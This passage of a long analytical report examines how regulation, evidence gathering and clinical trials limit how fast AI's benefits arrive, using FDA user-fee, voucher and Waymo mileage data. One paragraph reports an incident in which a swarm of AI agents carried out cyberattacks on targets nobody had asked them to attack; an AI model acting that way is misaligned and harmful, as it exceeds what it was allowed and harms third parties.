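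The loop includes no regulator, and it might not need more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the possibility that it needs no more chips in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. If each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubles the software's efficiency, each improvement comes sooner than the last. If it yields less than that, progress slows unless the company adds more chips. Eth and Davidson consider acceleration plausible.

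There is now direct evidence that the loop has started. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up AI development by 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, which applies the arithmetic of the critical path to computing. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

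Capable AI can also cause harm outside a laboratory before anyone approves it for use, and delays in medical approval don't protect against this. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same behaviour could have caused a catastrophe.

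### Why the economic effects would come late

Shulman explains why economic growth may stay flat until quite late, even as AI becomes more capable. When a country's population doubles, its output eventually doubles or more, because people can do every kind of work. Computers have so far done only a small share of the tasks in the economy. The world now does billions of times more arithmetic than human clerks once did, but extra arithmetic is worth little when the rest of the work still needs people. He estimates that doubling the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. That fraction should rise to one or beyond as AI becomes able to replace people in most tasks.

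Computing power was also small until recently. By Shulman's rough estimate, one of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about as much computation as a human brain. Adding ten million of them in a year would increase the world's total computing power by just over 0.1 per cent, if that total includes its eight billion human brains.

Approval rules would delay the effect further. An AI that could do most of the work in a hospital, but was allowed to do only a small part of it, would look like a minor tool in economic statistics. Anthropic's growth is consistent with this. Its revenue of $10 billion is very large for so young a company, but it is only about 0.02% of the $50 trillion that, according to Patel, the world pays in wages each year.

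This makes the view hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict modest economic effects in the near term, so weak growth figures are consistent with both views. Evidence from inside AI companies is more useful, especially on how much research speeds up when AI does more of it and which steps still slow it down.

### The questions that divide the three camps

Much of the disagreement is about things that could be measured, such as whether money speeds up regulatory review. If a regulator is slow because it has too few staff, a government that suddenly makes AI a priority can fix the problem within a few years, as Amodei and Shulman would hope. If agencies with bigger budgets still take just as long to review each file, Narayanan and Kapoor's position is stronger.

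How much of the wait is spent gathering evidence also matters, because rivalry can push a government to change a rule but can't shorten a five-year follow-up. Narayanan stresses how long clinical trials take, while Amodei thinks better drugs and better predictions would shorten them.

The camps also differ over what happens where no rule exists. The lack of a category delayed Heartflow's first product, but hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool before anyone had shown that it worked on their patients. A gap in the law can therefore mean a long wait or none, depending on the field, and Shulman's regulatory havens rely on there being no wait.

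Views also differ on what happens after approval. Amodei expects good medical products to reach patients and startups to displace slow firms, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need years to change how they work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, faster approval would save less time than it appears to.

Whether developers can avoid a step depends on why it exists. A simulation can replace an animal test if it predicts harm equally well. Moving a trial to a more lenient country helps only if the regulator at home accepts the results.

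For people who expect AI's capabilities to advance faster than its deployment, most of these questions affect only how long the public waits for AI's benefits. Their forecast for AI itself depends on whether the same delays also slow AI development. If building better models requires power stations that take years to connect, data from the outside world or a government's permission, institutions can slow AI's progress as well as its use. Amodei's proposed speed limits would make government permission one of those requirements.

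## Does a better-funded regulator decide faster?

The best evidence on whether extra money speeds up a regulator comes from the United States. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect more money in return for faster decisions on drugs, and in 2002 it did the same for medical devices. Economists can compare thousands of FDA decisions from before and after each change. Hardly any of the products involved AI, but the FDA also reviews medical AI.

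### Fees in exchange for deadlines

From 1987 to 1992, new drugs took an average of 28 months to go from application to approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their products and hire reviewers with the money. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 at first to $573,500 by 2004, when companies also paid annual fees for their factories and products.

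In exchange, the FDA agreed to review 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months, a limit that later fell to ten. For priority applications, which are mostly for novel drugs or for patients without a good treatment, the limit was six months. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA puts its income at risk if it misses its deadlines. By 2002 the fees paid for 47 per cent of the cost of processing drug applications.

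Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, studied 662 FDA-approved drugs with applications from late 1979 to 2002. They estimate that the average time from application to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times had already been falling by about 1.7 per cent a year. If that trend had continued, the average would have been 20.4 months in 2002, so the user fee acts account for about six of the ten months saved.

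That attribution assumes the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. The money and the deadlines also arrived together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the drop. The sample includes only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it leaves out late applications that were still pending in 2004. This makes the last few years look somewhat faster than they were. Even so, six months is a large effect, and the drop coincided with the law.

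The improvement also came early. The average had fallen to 14.9 months by 1997 and fell by only another 0.7 months over the next five years. Companies' payments grew throughout, from $28.5 million in 1993 to $149.1 million in 2002. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the FDA made the easy improvements first.

### An answer is not an approval

The FDA generally met its deadlines for reviewing applications, yet many drugs took far longer to be approved. The goal was to review a standard application within 12 months, but the FDA approved only 14 per cent of standard drugs in that time under the first version of the law and 20 per cent under the second. The slowest tenth of drugs took at least 42 months to be approved under the first version and at least 36 under the second.

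The reason is that the FDA can meet its deadline without approving the application. It often responds with a letter listing what is wrong, and the company then has to fix the problems and apply again. Berndt and colleagues compare this to academic publishing, where an editor may reply promptly but ask for revisions that may take the author a year.

Suppose the FDA takes 12 months to find a gap in a drug company's data, the company takes nine months to fill it, and the FDA takes six more to check the result. The drug reaches the market after 27 months. If extra staff let the FDA work twice as fast, the total falls by a third, to 18 months, because the company still needs nine months. Better funding can help a regulator tell a company sooner that its evidence is inadequate, but it doesn't shorten the time the company needs to produce the missing evidence.

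### What a hundred more staff achieved

Staff numbers are a more direct measure of what money buys. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers, although critics of the 1992 law had feared that drug companies were buying hasty approvals with their fees. A government that dislikes industry fees could presumably get the same speed by paying for the reviewers itself.

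The estimate comes from differences over time, so it may include the effects of other changes that happened as the staff grew. The rate also can't hold indefinitely, since at 3.3 months per hundred people, about 430 more staff would reduce a 14.2-month wait to zero. Once the backlog is gone, new reviewers help only to the extent that several people can divide the work on one application. A chemist, a statistician and a doctor can read different parts of a drug application at once, but somebody still has to combine their findings and decide.

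### Why device fees did less

Software such as Heartflow's counts as a medical device, so the device law is a closer guide to medical AI. Its record is much less encouraging. In *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act*, a working paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Sun and Ferguson (2016) used nearly the same method as the research on drug fees. Their data from 1991 to 2012 covered 825 applications for the riskiest devices, which need substantial clinical testing, and 67,491 through the easier 510(k) route.

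Before the law took effect, review times were falling by 8 per cent a year for the riskiest devices and 4.5 per cent for the others. They fell no faster afterwards, and the estimates suggest that the decline slowed. In a 2006 report that the FDA commissioned, 70 per cent of manufacturers said that the law had not meaningfully reduced review times.

One likely explanation is that the FDA had already made the easy improvements. If the wait for the riskiest devices fell by 8 per cent every year between 1991 and 2002, it fell by about 60 per cent overall. Drug approval times had been falling much more slowly before 1992, which left more room to shorten them.

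The device deadlines were also too loose to force a change. For the riskiest devices, the law's target for 2006 was a final decision within 320 days on 80 per cent of applications. The FDA was already meeting that limit for about 90 per cent of applications from 2002 to 2004, so it had little reason to hurry, and by 2006 the share had slipped to 81 per cent. Another problem was that fee income fell short of the planned amounts at first.

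The device fees may have helped despite this result, because Sun and Ferguson assume that review times would have kept falling at the old rate without the law. If the decline was about to end, the fees may have sustained it, and their method would miss that. Still, the result suggests that money helps most where an agency has a backlog to clear and a deadline tight enough to matter. An agency with neither may not get much faster when its budget grows.

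### What a month of faster review is worth

In one case, a company can lawfully buy a faster decision on a drug. Congress rewards companies with a priority review voucher for developing drugs for certain tropical or rare childhood diseases. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to get a six-month deadline for a different drug that would normally get ten months. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* explains that whoever uses the voucher also pays the FDA an extra fee.

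AbbVie paid United Therapeutics $350 million for a priority review voucher in 2015, and Abeona Therapeutics sold one for $155 million in 2025. According to *Priority Review Vouchers Post Lower Average Approval Times Than Priority NMEs*, an analysis in the trade publication Pink Sheet, a drug with a voucher wins approval 3.9 months sooner on average than a new drug under standard review. At that average, the buyer paid about $90 million per month saved in 2015 and about $40 million in 2025. These prices apply to likely bestsellers, because a company with a minor drug would not bid.

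If a reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including office and support, a hundred reviewers would cost $30 million a year. If Carpenter and colleagues' estimate still held, they would take 3.3 months off every application. A single company pays five times that $30 million for a similar saving on one drug.

If more staff saved time that cheaply today, drug companies should be pressing for higher fees and shorter deadlines every time the law comes up for renewal. Companies negotiate both with the FDA, yet the standard review goal has stayed at ten months since the early 2000s. Perhaps each company would rather its rivals paid for faster reviews. But we would also expect the goal to stay the same if the backlog had gone and a hundred more reviewers now saved much less than 3.3 months.

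The voucher itself adds almost no capacity, because the buyer pays the company that earned the voucher. The buyer moves up the queue, and another applicant may have to wait longer. FDA officials told government auditors in 2016 that the voucher work interfered with setting priorities by public health need, according to CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a submission from a consumer advocacy group.

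### An attempt to review drugs in two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a much faster scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months. Companies can't sell these vouchers. To qualify, a drug must serve one of five national priorities, which include affordability and American manufacturing as well as medical need.

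Much of the time saved comes from starting early. FDA asks companies to send their manufacturing data and proposed labels at least 60 days before the last part of the application, according to its slides *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. Reviewers then stay in close contact with the company, so questions need not wait weeks for an answer. A council of senior officials discusses the drug with the reviewers shortly before the decision.

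This makes the headline times hard to compare with ordinary ones. *CNPV Dashboard* (2026), an unofficial tracker, lists 60 days for the early material, 14 to 21 for checking that the application is complete, and 30 to 60 for the review, for a total of 104 to 141 days. Makary said the FDA had approved the lung cancer drug Hernexeos in 44 days and a combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 55. Both counts began when the FDA accepted the application. An analysis by the regulatory news service Agency IQ, reported in *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026), put the times at 104 and 90 days from submission.

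FDA can approve treatments very quickly, sometimes in less than three months. It approved Foundayo, Eli Lilly's obesity pill, 50 days after filing and 294 days before the ordinary deadline. FDA says it approved the first gene therapy for a form of inherited deafness 61 days after filing. Daraxonrasib won approval a month after its maker completed the application (Wu, 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*).

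*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Nine were still in the programme. The FDA took four months to refuse the other drug, bitopertin, a treatment for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful.

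These review times are informative because the FDA's resources were not growing. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press report from January 2026, says that a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left over the previous year. The agency sped up reviews by putting favoured applications first and cutting what Makary called "idle time". Much of an ordinary ten-month review must therefore be time when nobody needs to be working on the application.

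It is harder to say how much, because these were not typical drugs. FDA staff told the Associated Press that they had picked some of the early ones because they could vet them quickly. Augmentin XR, the first to win approval, was an antibiotic the agency had originally approved in 2002. CSPI found that at least nine of the 22 were already in another FDA programme for speeding up or assisting review. Even daraxonrasib's one-month approval was typical for a breakthrough cancer drug under the FDA's existing cancer programmes, according to McGovern, and the council of senior officials never vetted it.

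The figures also don't show what happened to other companies' applications. The FDA's dermatology division reportedly had to work on nothing but bitopertin, and still asked for more time. If other companies waited longer as a result, the net time saved is smaller than the list of approvals suggests. An agency can prioritize 22 drugs this way, but not every application.

### Objections from inside and outside the agency

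Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, thinks two months is too short for a thorough evaluation. He called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", Eglovitch (2026) reports in *DIA* from an industry conference. Stein argues that companies spend seven to 12 years developing a drug, so some months of checking are reasonable. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre in 2025, said the voucher programme should aim for efficiency rather than speed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

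The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before the review begins. Lilly wanted this done in one week for its obesity pill and got two weeks. When staff objected that some data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, a senior official told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." Two agency leaders declined to take responsibility for signing approvals, partly because they doubted the scheme was legal.

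Reviewers could still stop or delay a drug. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA delayed bitopertin over concerns about the trial data and possible abuse of the drug. It also delayed Tzield, a diabetes drug, after reports of patient harm, including a death. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, took the refusal of bitopertin as a sign that the process was working. He says in BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* that a faster review does not guarantee approval. The delays also show that two months is not enough when the data raise a difficult question.

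The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department says it is continuing. The user-fee law, by contrast, has lasted more than thirty years because Congress and the industry keep renewing it. A commissioner can get results much sooner by making a few products a priority, but companies planning a five-year project can't rely on the next commissioner to do the same.

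### What haste costs in safety

A regulator can also save time by checking less, so faster decisions are not necessarily better. CSPI cites research on new drugs from 1997 to 2014, which found that those approved through the FDA's expedited routes had a 38 per cent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels than the others. Hurried review may be one reason, but some of these routes also let companies apply with less evidence, such as a change in a blood test instead of longer survival. Doctors would then learn more about the risks after approval, however long the FDA took to review the application.

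Deadlines give a better test because their timing doesn't depend on how dangerous a drug is. Daniel Carpenter, who led the staffing study, examined them with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. After the 1992 law, the FDA began to approve many drugs in the last weeks before their deadlines. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were about five times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline. Because withdrawals are rare, this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 times to almost 28.

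FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter's group corrected the errors and maintained that the pattern was still there. In 2012 he and other colleagues found a similar pattern for a wider set of problems, including severe safety warnings.

Drugs that reach the deadline may be riskier because they are harder to review, not because the FDA rushed them, since it can finish the easy ones early. But the hardest drugs should often miss the deadline, and those were in the comparison group, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A tired committee with a week left could plausibly make mistakes. The evidence is strong enough to justify concern, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a given deadline causes.

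Delay also kills people, if the drug works. Tomas Philipson, Berndt and two colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the user-fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 years. On those figures the faster reviews were well worth having, even if they caused some of the withdrawals. (Philipson had advised the FDA's commissioner while working on the earlier study of approval times.)

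Shortening reviews further may not always be worthwhile. In the 1990s the FDA was hiring as it sped up, so it could save time without giving each application less attention. Under the new vouchers, a shrinking staff was supposed to work several times faster. It is too early to judge the safety of drugs that have been on sale for less than a year, and the older studies provide little evidence about reviews this short.

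### How much of a review is a queue

In the early 1990s, much of the time a drug spent in review was waiting time, or close to it. More staff and firm deadlines cut about six months from a two-year wait, most of it within five years. The national vouchers suggest that several more months of an ordinary review are waiting time, at least for a well-prepared application that raises no hard questions. But those months are harder to remove with more funding. The FDA removed them for a few drugs by giving those drugs its full attention, and doing the same for every drug would take many more reviewers working closely with companies long before they apply.

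Extra funding saves less time as the backlog clears, and device fees may have been introduced when there was little backlog left. The remaining time goes partly to careful reading, which several reviewers can share only up to a point, and partly to the company's repairs to a weak application, which more money for the regulator does little to speed up. If AI produced a flood of new drugs and devices, as Amodei expects, the backlog would return, and hiring reviewers would again save a lot of time.

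Even a much faster review would leave most of the wait in place. On Stein's figure of seven to 12 years for development, cutting the review from ten months to two would shorten the whole path by only 5 to 9 per cent. Berndt and colleagues also found no appreciable effect of the user-fee law on the speed of clinical testing before an application.

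## How much of the wait is the gathering of evidence?

For drugs, gathering evidence takes up most of the wait. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, used data on 106 drugs from ten companies to estimate that an average of 97 months pass between the first dose given to a person and approval. Clinical trials take up 81 of those months, about five-sixths of the total, and the regulator has the application for the last 16.

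Money can shorten this wait when the evidence builds up with volume. Each mile driven or patient treated adds a little, so a company can collect the evidence sooner by running more cars or opening more hospitals. But some evidence builds up only with calendar time. A study of whether patients are still alive after five years has to follow them for five years, however many it enrolls.

### How many miles without a death

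Gathering evidence that driverless cars are safe is almost entirely a matter of driving enough miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. The rate for 2025 was nearly the same, at an estimated 1.10, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

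Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any one mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is tiny. A clean record is convincing if a car that dangerous would have been unlikely to achieve it. For confidence C, its chance of doing so must be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of miles that must be driven without a death is almost exactly 3 divided by the death rate per mile. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles.

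Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to gather the evidence. A thousand cars would need 15 months, and ten thousand would need less than seven weeks. In theory, then, a company could eliminate almost all of the wait by buying more cars.

But 275 million miles is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. Passing this test would also show only that the car is no worse than the benchmark. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for harder tests and the time each would take at 4 million miles a week. Waymo said in March 2026 that its cars were driving more than that.

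| What the test has to show about deaths | Miles | 100 cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, if no one dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (50% chance of detecting this) | 5 billion | 225 years | 24 years |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
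| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 518 years | 55 years |

If the car were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". But if it truly caused 80 per cent fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would be enough for a better than four-in-five chance of showing that it was safer. Amodei's point that drugs with large effects need only small trials applies to cars too.

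### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). They drove roughly 50 million miles in those three months, whereas the first 50 million or so took four years, from 2021 to 2024.

The new total does not show that the cars cause fewer deaths, although it is close to 275 million. Waymo itself says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The formula also applies only to a record with no deaths, so somebody has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in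 August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Deaths like these should be included in Waymo's count because the figure of 1.09 covers everyone killed on the road, whoever was to blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that a striking number of the 78 crashes it examined, all of which had caused an injury or set off an airbag, involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Excluding the crashes that weren't Waymo's fault without doing the same for human drivers would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

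The benchmark is a poor match in other ways. It covers the whole country and includes motorways, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas where it rarely snows. The units also differ. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure records one death, while a count of vehicles in fatal crashes records two. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, warns that comparing these two kinds of rate is mathematically invalid.

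The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo's cars were in roughly three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 that would have been expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the data behind them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, independently found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 50 million miles. The reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police was smaller, at 68 per cent overall and 35 per cent in San Francisco.

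So it is reasonable to conclude that these cars injure far fewer people on the streets they have driven. They very probably kill fewer as well, since a car that avoids nearly all serious injuries is unlikely to cause as many deaths, but they have not yet driven enough miles to prove that from the mileage alone.

The 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software. Combining them is normal in vehicle safety research, but a good record for last year's software does not prove that this year's is safe. Adding cars only partly solves this problem. At 4 million miles a week, each version would need about 16 months to drive its own 275 million miles, and the company would want to replace it long before then. Waymo instead bases each release decision on tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

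Spending also can't produce evidence that a company keeps private. IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### Letting the evidence build up in use

Most of Waymo's miles came from carrying passengers, after the authorities had allowed it to operate. Kalra and Paddock had concluded in 2016 that no company could drive enough test miles before release to establish its cars' death rate. They recommended pilot schemes, and rules designed to change as results came in. An authority that follows this advice still has to wait for the evidence, but the public can use the product in the meantime.

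Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. An earlier pilot there let software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that people oversee the first refills, and that the system later works alone unless it refers a case to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes to treatment.

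In October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample for later patients.

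The formula for clean miles also shows how low an error rate those thresholds can establish. If the AI makes no serious error with 100 patients, its serious error rate is probably below 3 per cent. After 500, it is probably below 0.6 per cent. That seems adequate for acne, since the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels and most mistakes would be mild. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000, because ruling out that rate would take about 30,000. The thresholds are also based on the number of patients, not on time, so if 500 people sign up in a fortnight, doctors will stop checking every decision before a slow side effect has had time to appear.

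Large amounts of evidence are easiest to gather when the test runs on a computer. A laboratory that wants to know how often a language model gives a dangerous answer can send it thousands of prompts in an afternoon. Yet many standard tests are too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts with a newer one that does so half as often. Detecting the improvement reliably takes about 3,700 prompts per model, but the eight test sets examined in the paper would detect it only 15 to 59 per cent of the time. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1 per cent takes only about 300 prompts without a failure. Writing more prompts costs little, so the test sets should be easy to enlarge, provided that the prompts resemble what real users ask.

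### Where the time goes in a clinical trial

A clinical trial combines both kinds of evidence. In the simplest case, its length is the number of patients needed divided by the number all the hospitals together can recruit each month, plus the time the last patient has to be followed. Extra money shortens only the recruitment.

In Heartflow's DECIDE study, for example, enrolment at 30 sites took about two years and follow-up took another year. With twice as many equally productive sites, the study would have taken about two years, and with ten times as many, a little over 14 months. Adding sites could not have brought it below 12 months, because the follow-up would still have taken a year.

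Drug trials usually come in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on a large group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that on average 20 months pass between the start of phase 1 and the start of phase 2, another 30 before phase 3 begins, and 31 more before the company applies for approval. The drugs in their sample were first tested in people between 1995 and 2007, so newer trials may differ.

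The averages suggest that many companies already overlap the phases, which reduces the time lost between them to analysing results and planning the next trial. Phase 1 testing lasts 33 months, but phase 2 starts after 20. There may still be idle time, because a phase can include several trials for different purposes, and the trial that decides the drug's future may have to wait for an earlier one. A company that starts phase 3 before phase 2 has finished also risks a great deal of money on a drug that may not work. More money mainly lets companies take that risk more often.

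### What money bought for the COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments and companies took that bet on a very large scale. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine on 27 July, and the FDA authorised it less than five months later, on 11 December. Drugs take an average of 47 months from the start of phase 3 to approval.

Recruitment was one of the steps that money shortened. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) reports that 152 sites enrolled 43,548 people by the middle of November. A single trial plan covered all three phases, so the companies didn't have to stop and set up a new study after each one. They also built up manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. That investment was safer because the American government had agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them.

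The spread of the virus, which did not depend on spending, also shortened the trial. The trial was designed to end after a set number of infections, much as a test of driverless cars depends on the number of crashes. It reached its main result with 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many volunteers to collect that many cases in the same time.

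Part of the wait was fixed, however many people volunteered. Volunteers received their two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose to check for side effects. Together those requirements take nearly three months. Amodei's view that two months could have been enough for the whole process therefore assumes a change in what the FDA would accept as evidence.

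The short trial also left things unknown. About 21,700 people received the vaccine, enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a side effect that strikes more than about one person in 7,200. Doctors recognised a rarer one, inflammation of the heart muscle in some young men, only in 2021, when millions of people had been vaccinated. Mass vaccination quickly provided the numbers needed to detect it, but nobody could have known in 2020 how long protection would last, because measuring that takes time however many people are vaccinated. Authorising the vaccine without those answers was clearly right given how many people were dying, but the same risk would not have been justified for a drug that treats a mild illness.

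### Drugs that AI helped to design

AI has so far saved the most time before human trials begin. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a company's report that AI helped it go from the start of discovery to a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 18 months. This usually takes at least five to six years.

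The company is Insilico Medicine and the drug is now called rentosertib. Xu and colleagues (2025) published its phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine*. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising because the disease normally gets steadily worse, but the trial was small and tested mainly for safety.

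Treatment can take up only a small part of a trial's length. In this trial, each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but the company announced the first dose in June 2023 and first reported results in November 2024, about 17 months later. Recruiting patients and running the study must have taken most of the remaining time. Using more hospitals might have shortened that part, but better drug design could not have.

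Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. The software firm Schrödinger and the drug company Nimbus designed it using simulations of how molecules bind, along with machine learning. Takeda later bought the drug and reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in phase 3. It still had to go through each phase of human testing.

If discovery takes 18 months instead of five and a half years, and the clinical stages and review still take the average 97 months, the whole path shortens by a little under a third. AI could save more time if it chose drugs that were less likely to fail, since companies would then waste fewer years on the wrong ones. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works,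 only about 40 per cent had succeeded, roughly the historical average. The number of drugs was small, so these rates may change, but they do not yet suggest that AI makes the later trials less necessary.

### How much faster could research go?

Hebenstreit and colleagues also estimated how much AI might eventually speed up biomedical research as a whole, based on 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications. They suggest that today's AI could roughly double the pace, and that much more capable systems could do physical laboratory work 25 times as fast and mental work, such as reading papers and analysing data, 100 times as fast.

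They then divide a project's time into a part that shrinks by the speed-up factor and a part that stays fixed. Their example is a 36-month project, with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are fixed because cells or animals have to grow. At the highest speeds the project takes 3.6 months, and the fixed months rise from 8 to 83 per cent of the total. Infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.6 months.

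The result depends heavily on those three months, which are an assumption. If all 12 months of laboratory work were fixed, as they might be in a study of ageing mice, the same AI would shorten the project only to about a year. The speed-ups also come from favourable cases. One is based on software that writes an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for human editors. Several of the laboratory figures come from robots that run many experiments at once, around the clock, which raises throughput without making any single experiment finish sooner.

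Eight senior biomedical researchers were asked to apply the estimates to projects they had led, and they doubted many of the estimates. Their projects had taken an average of 72 months. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the 100-fold figure was too high, and seven of eight said the same about the 25-fold figure for running them. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". Another had needed to measure an effect three months after treatment. Half or more of those who answered found the high figures plausible for ethics approval and for writing up results.

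The sample was only eight people, and researchers may underrate tools they have never used. But their objections about blood samples and follow-up don't depend on how capable the AI is. By contrast, journals and ethics boards could remove much of the paperwork delay if they chose to, because very little of that time is spent working. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, so at the slow end it would last longer than the whole 3.6-month project. One study found that peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round.

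### Measuring something that happens sooner

Researchers can avoid a long follow-up by measuring a substitute that changes earlier, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is a good one because drugs that keep it low reliably prevent illness and death. Researchers can therefore show within months that a new HIV drug works, rather than waiting years to count deaths.

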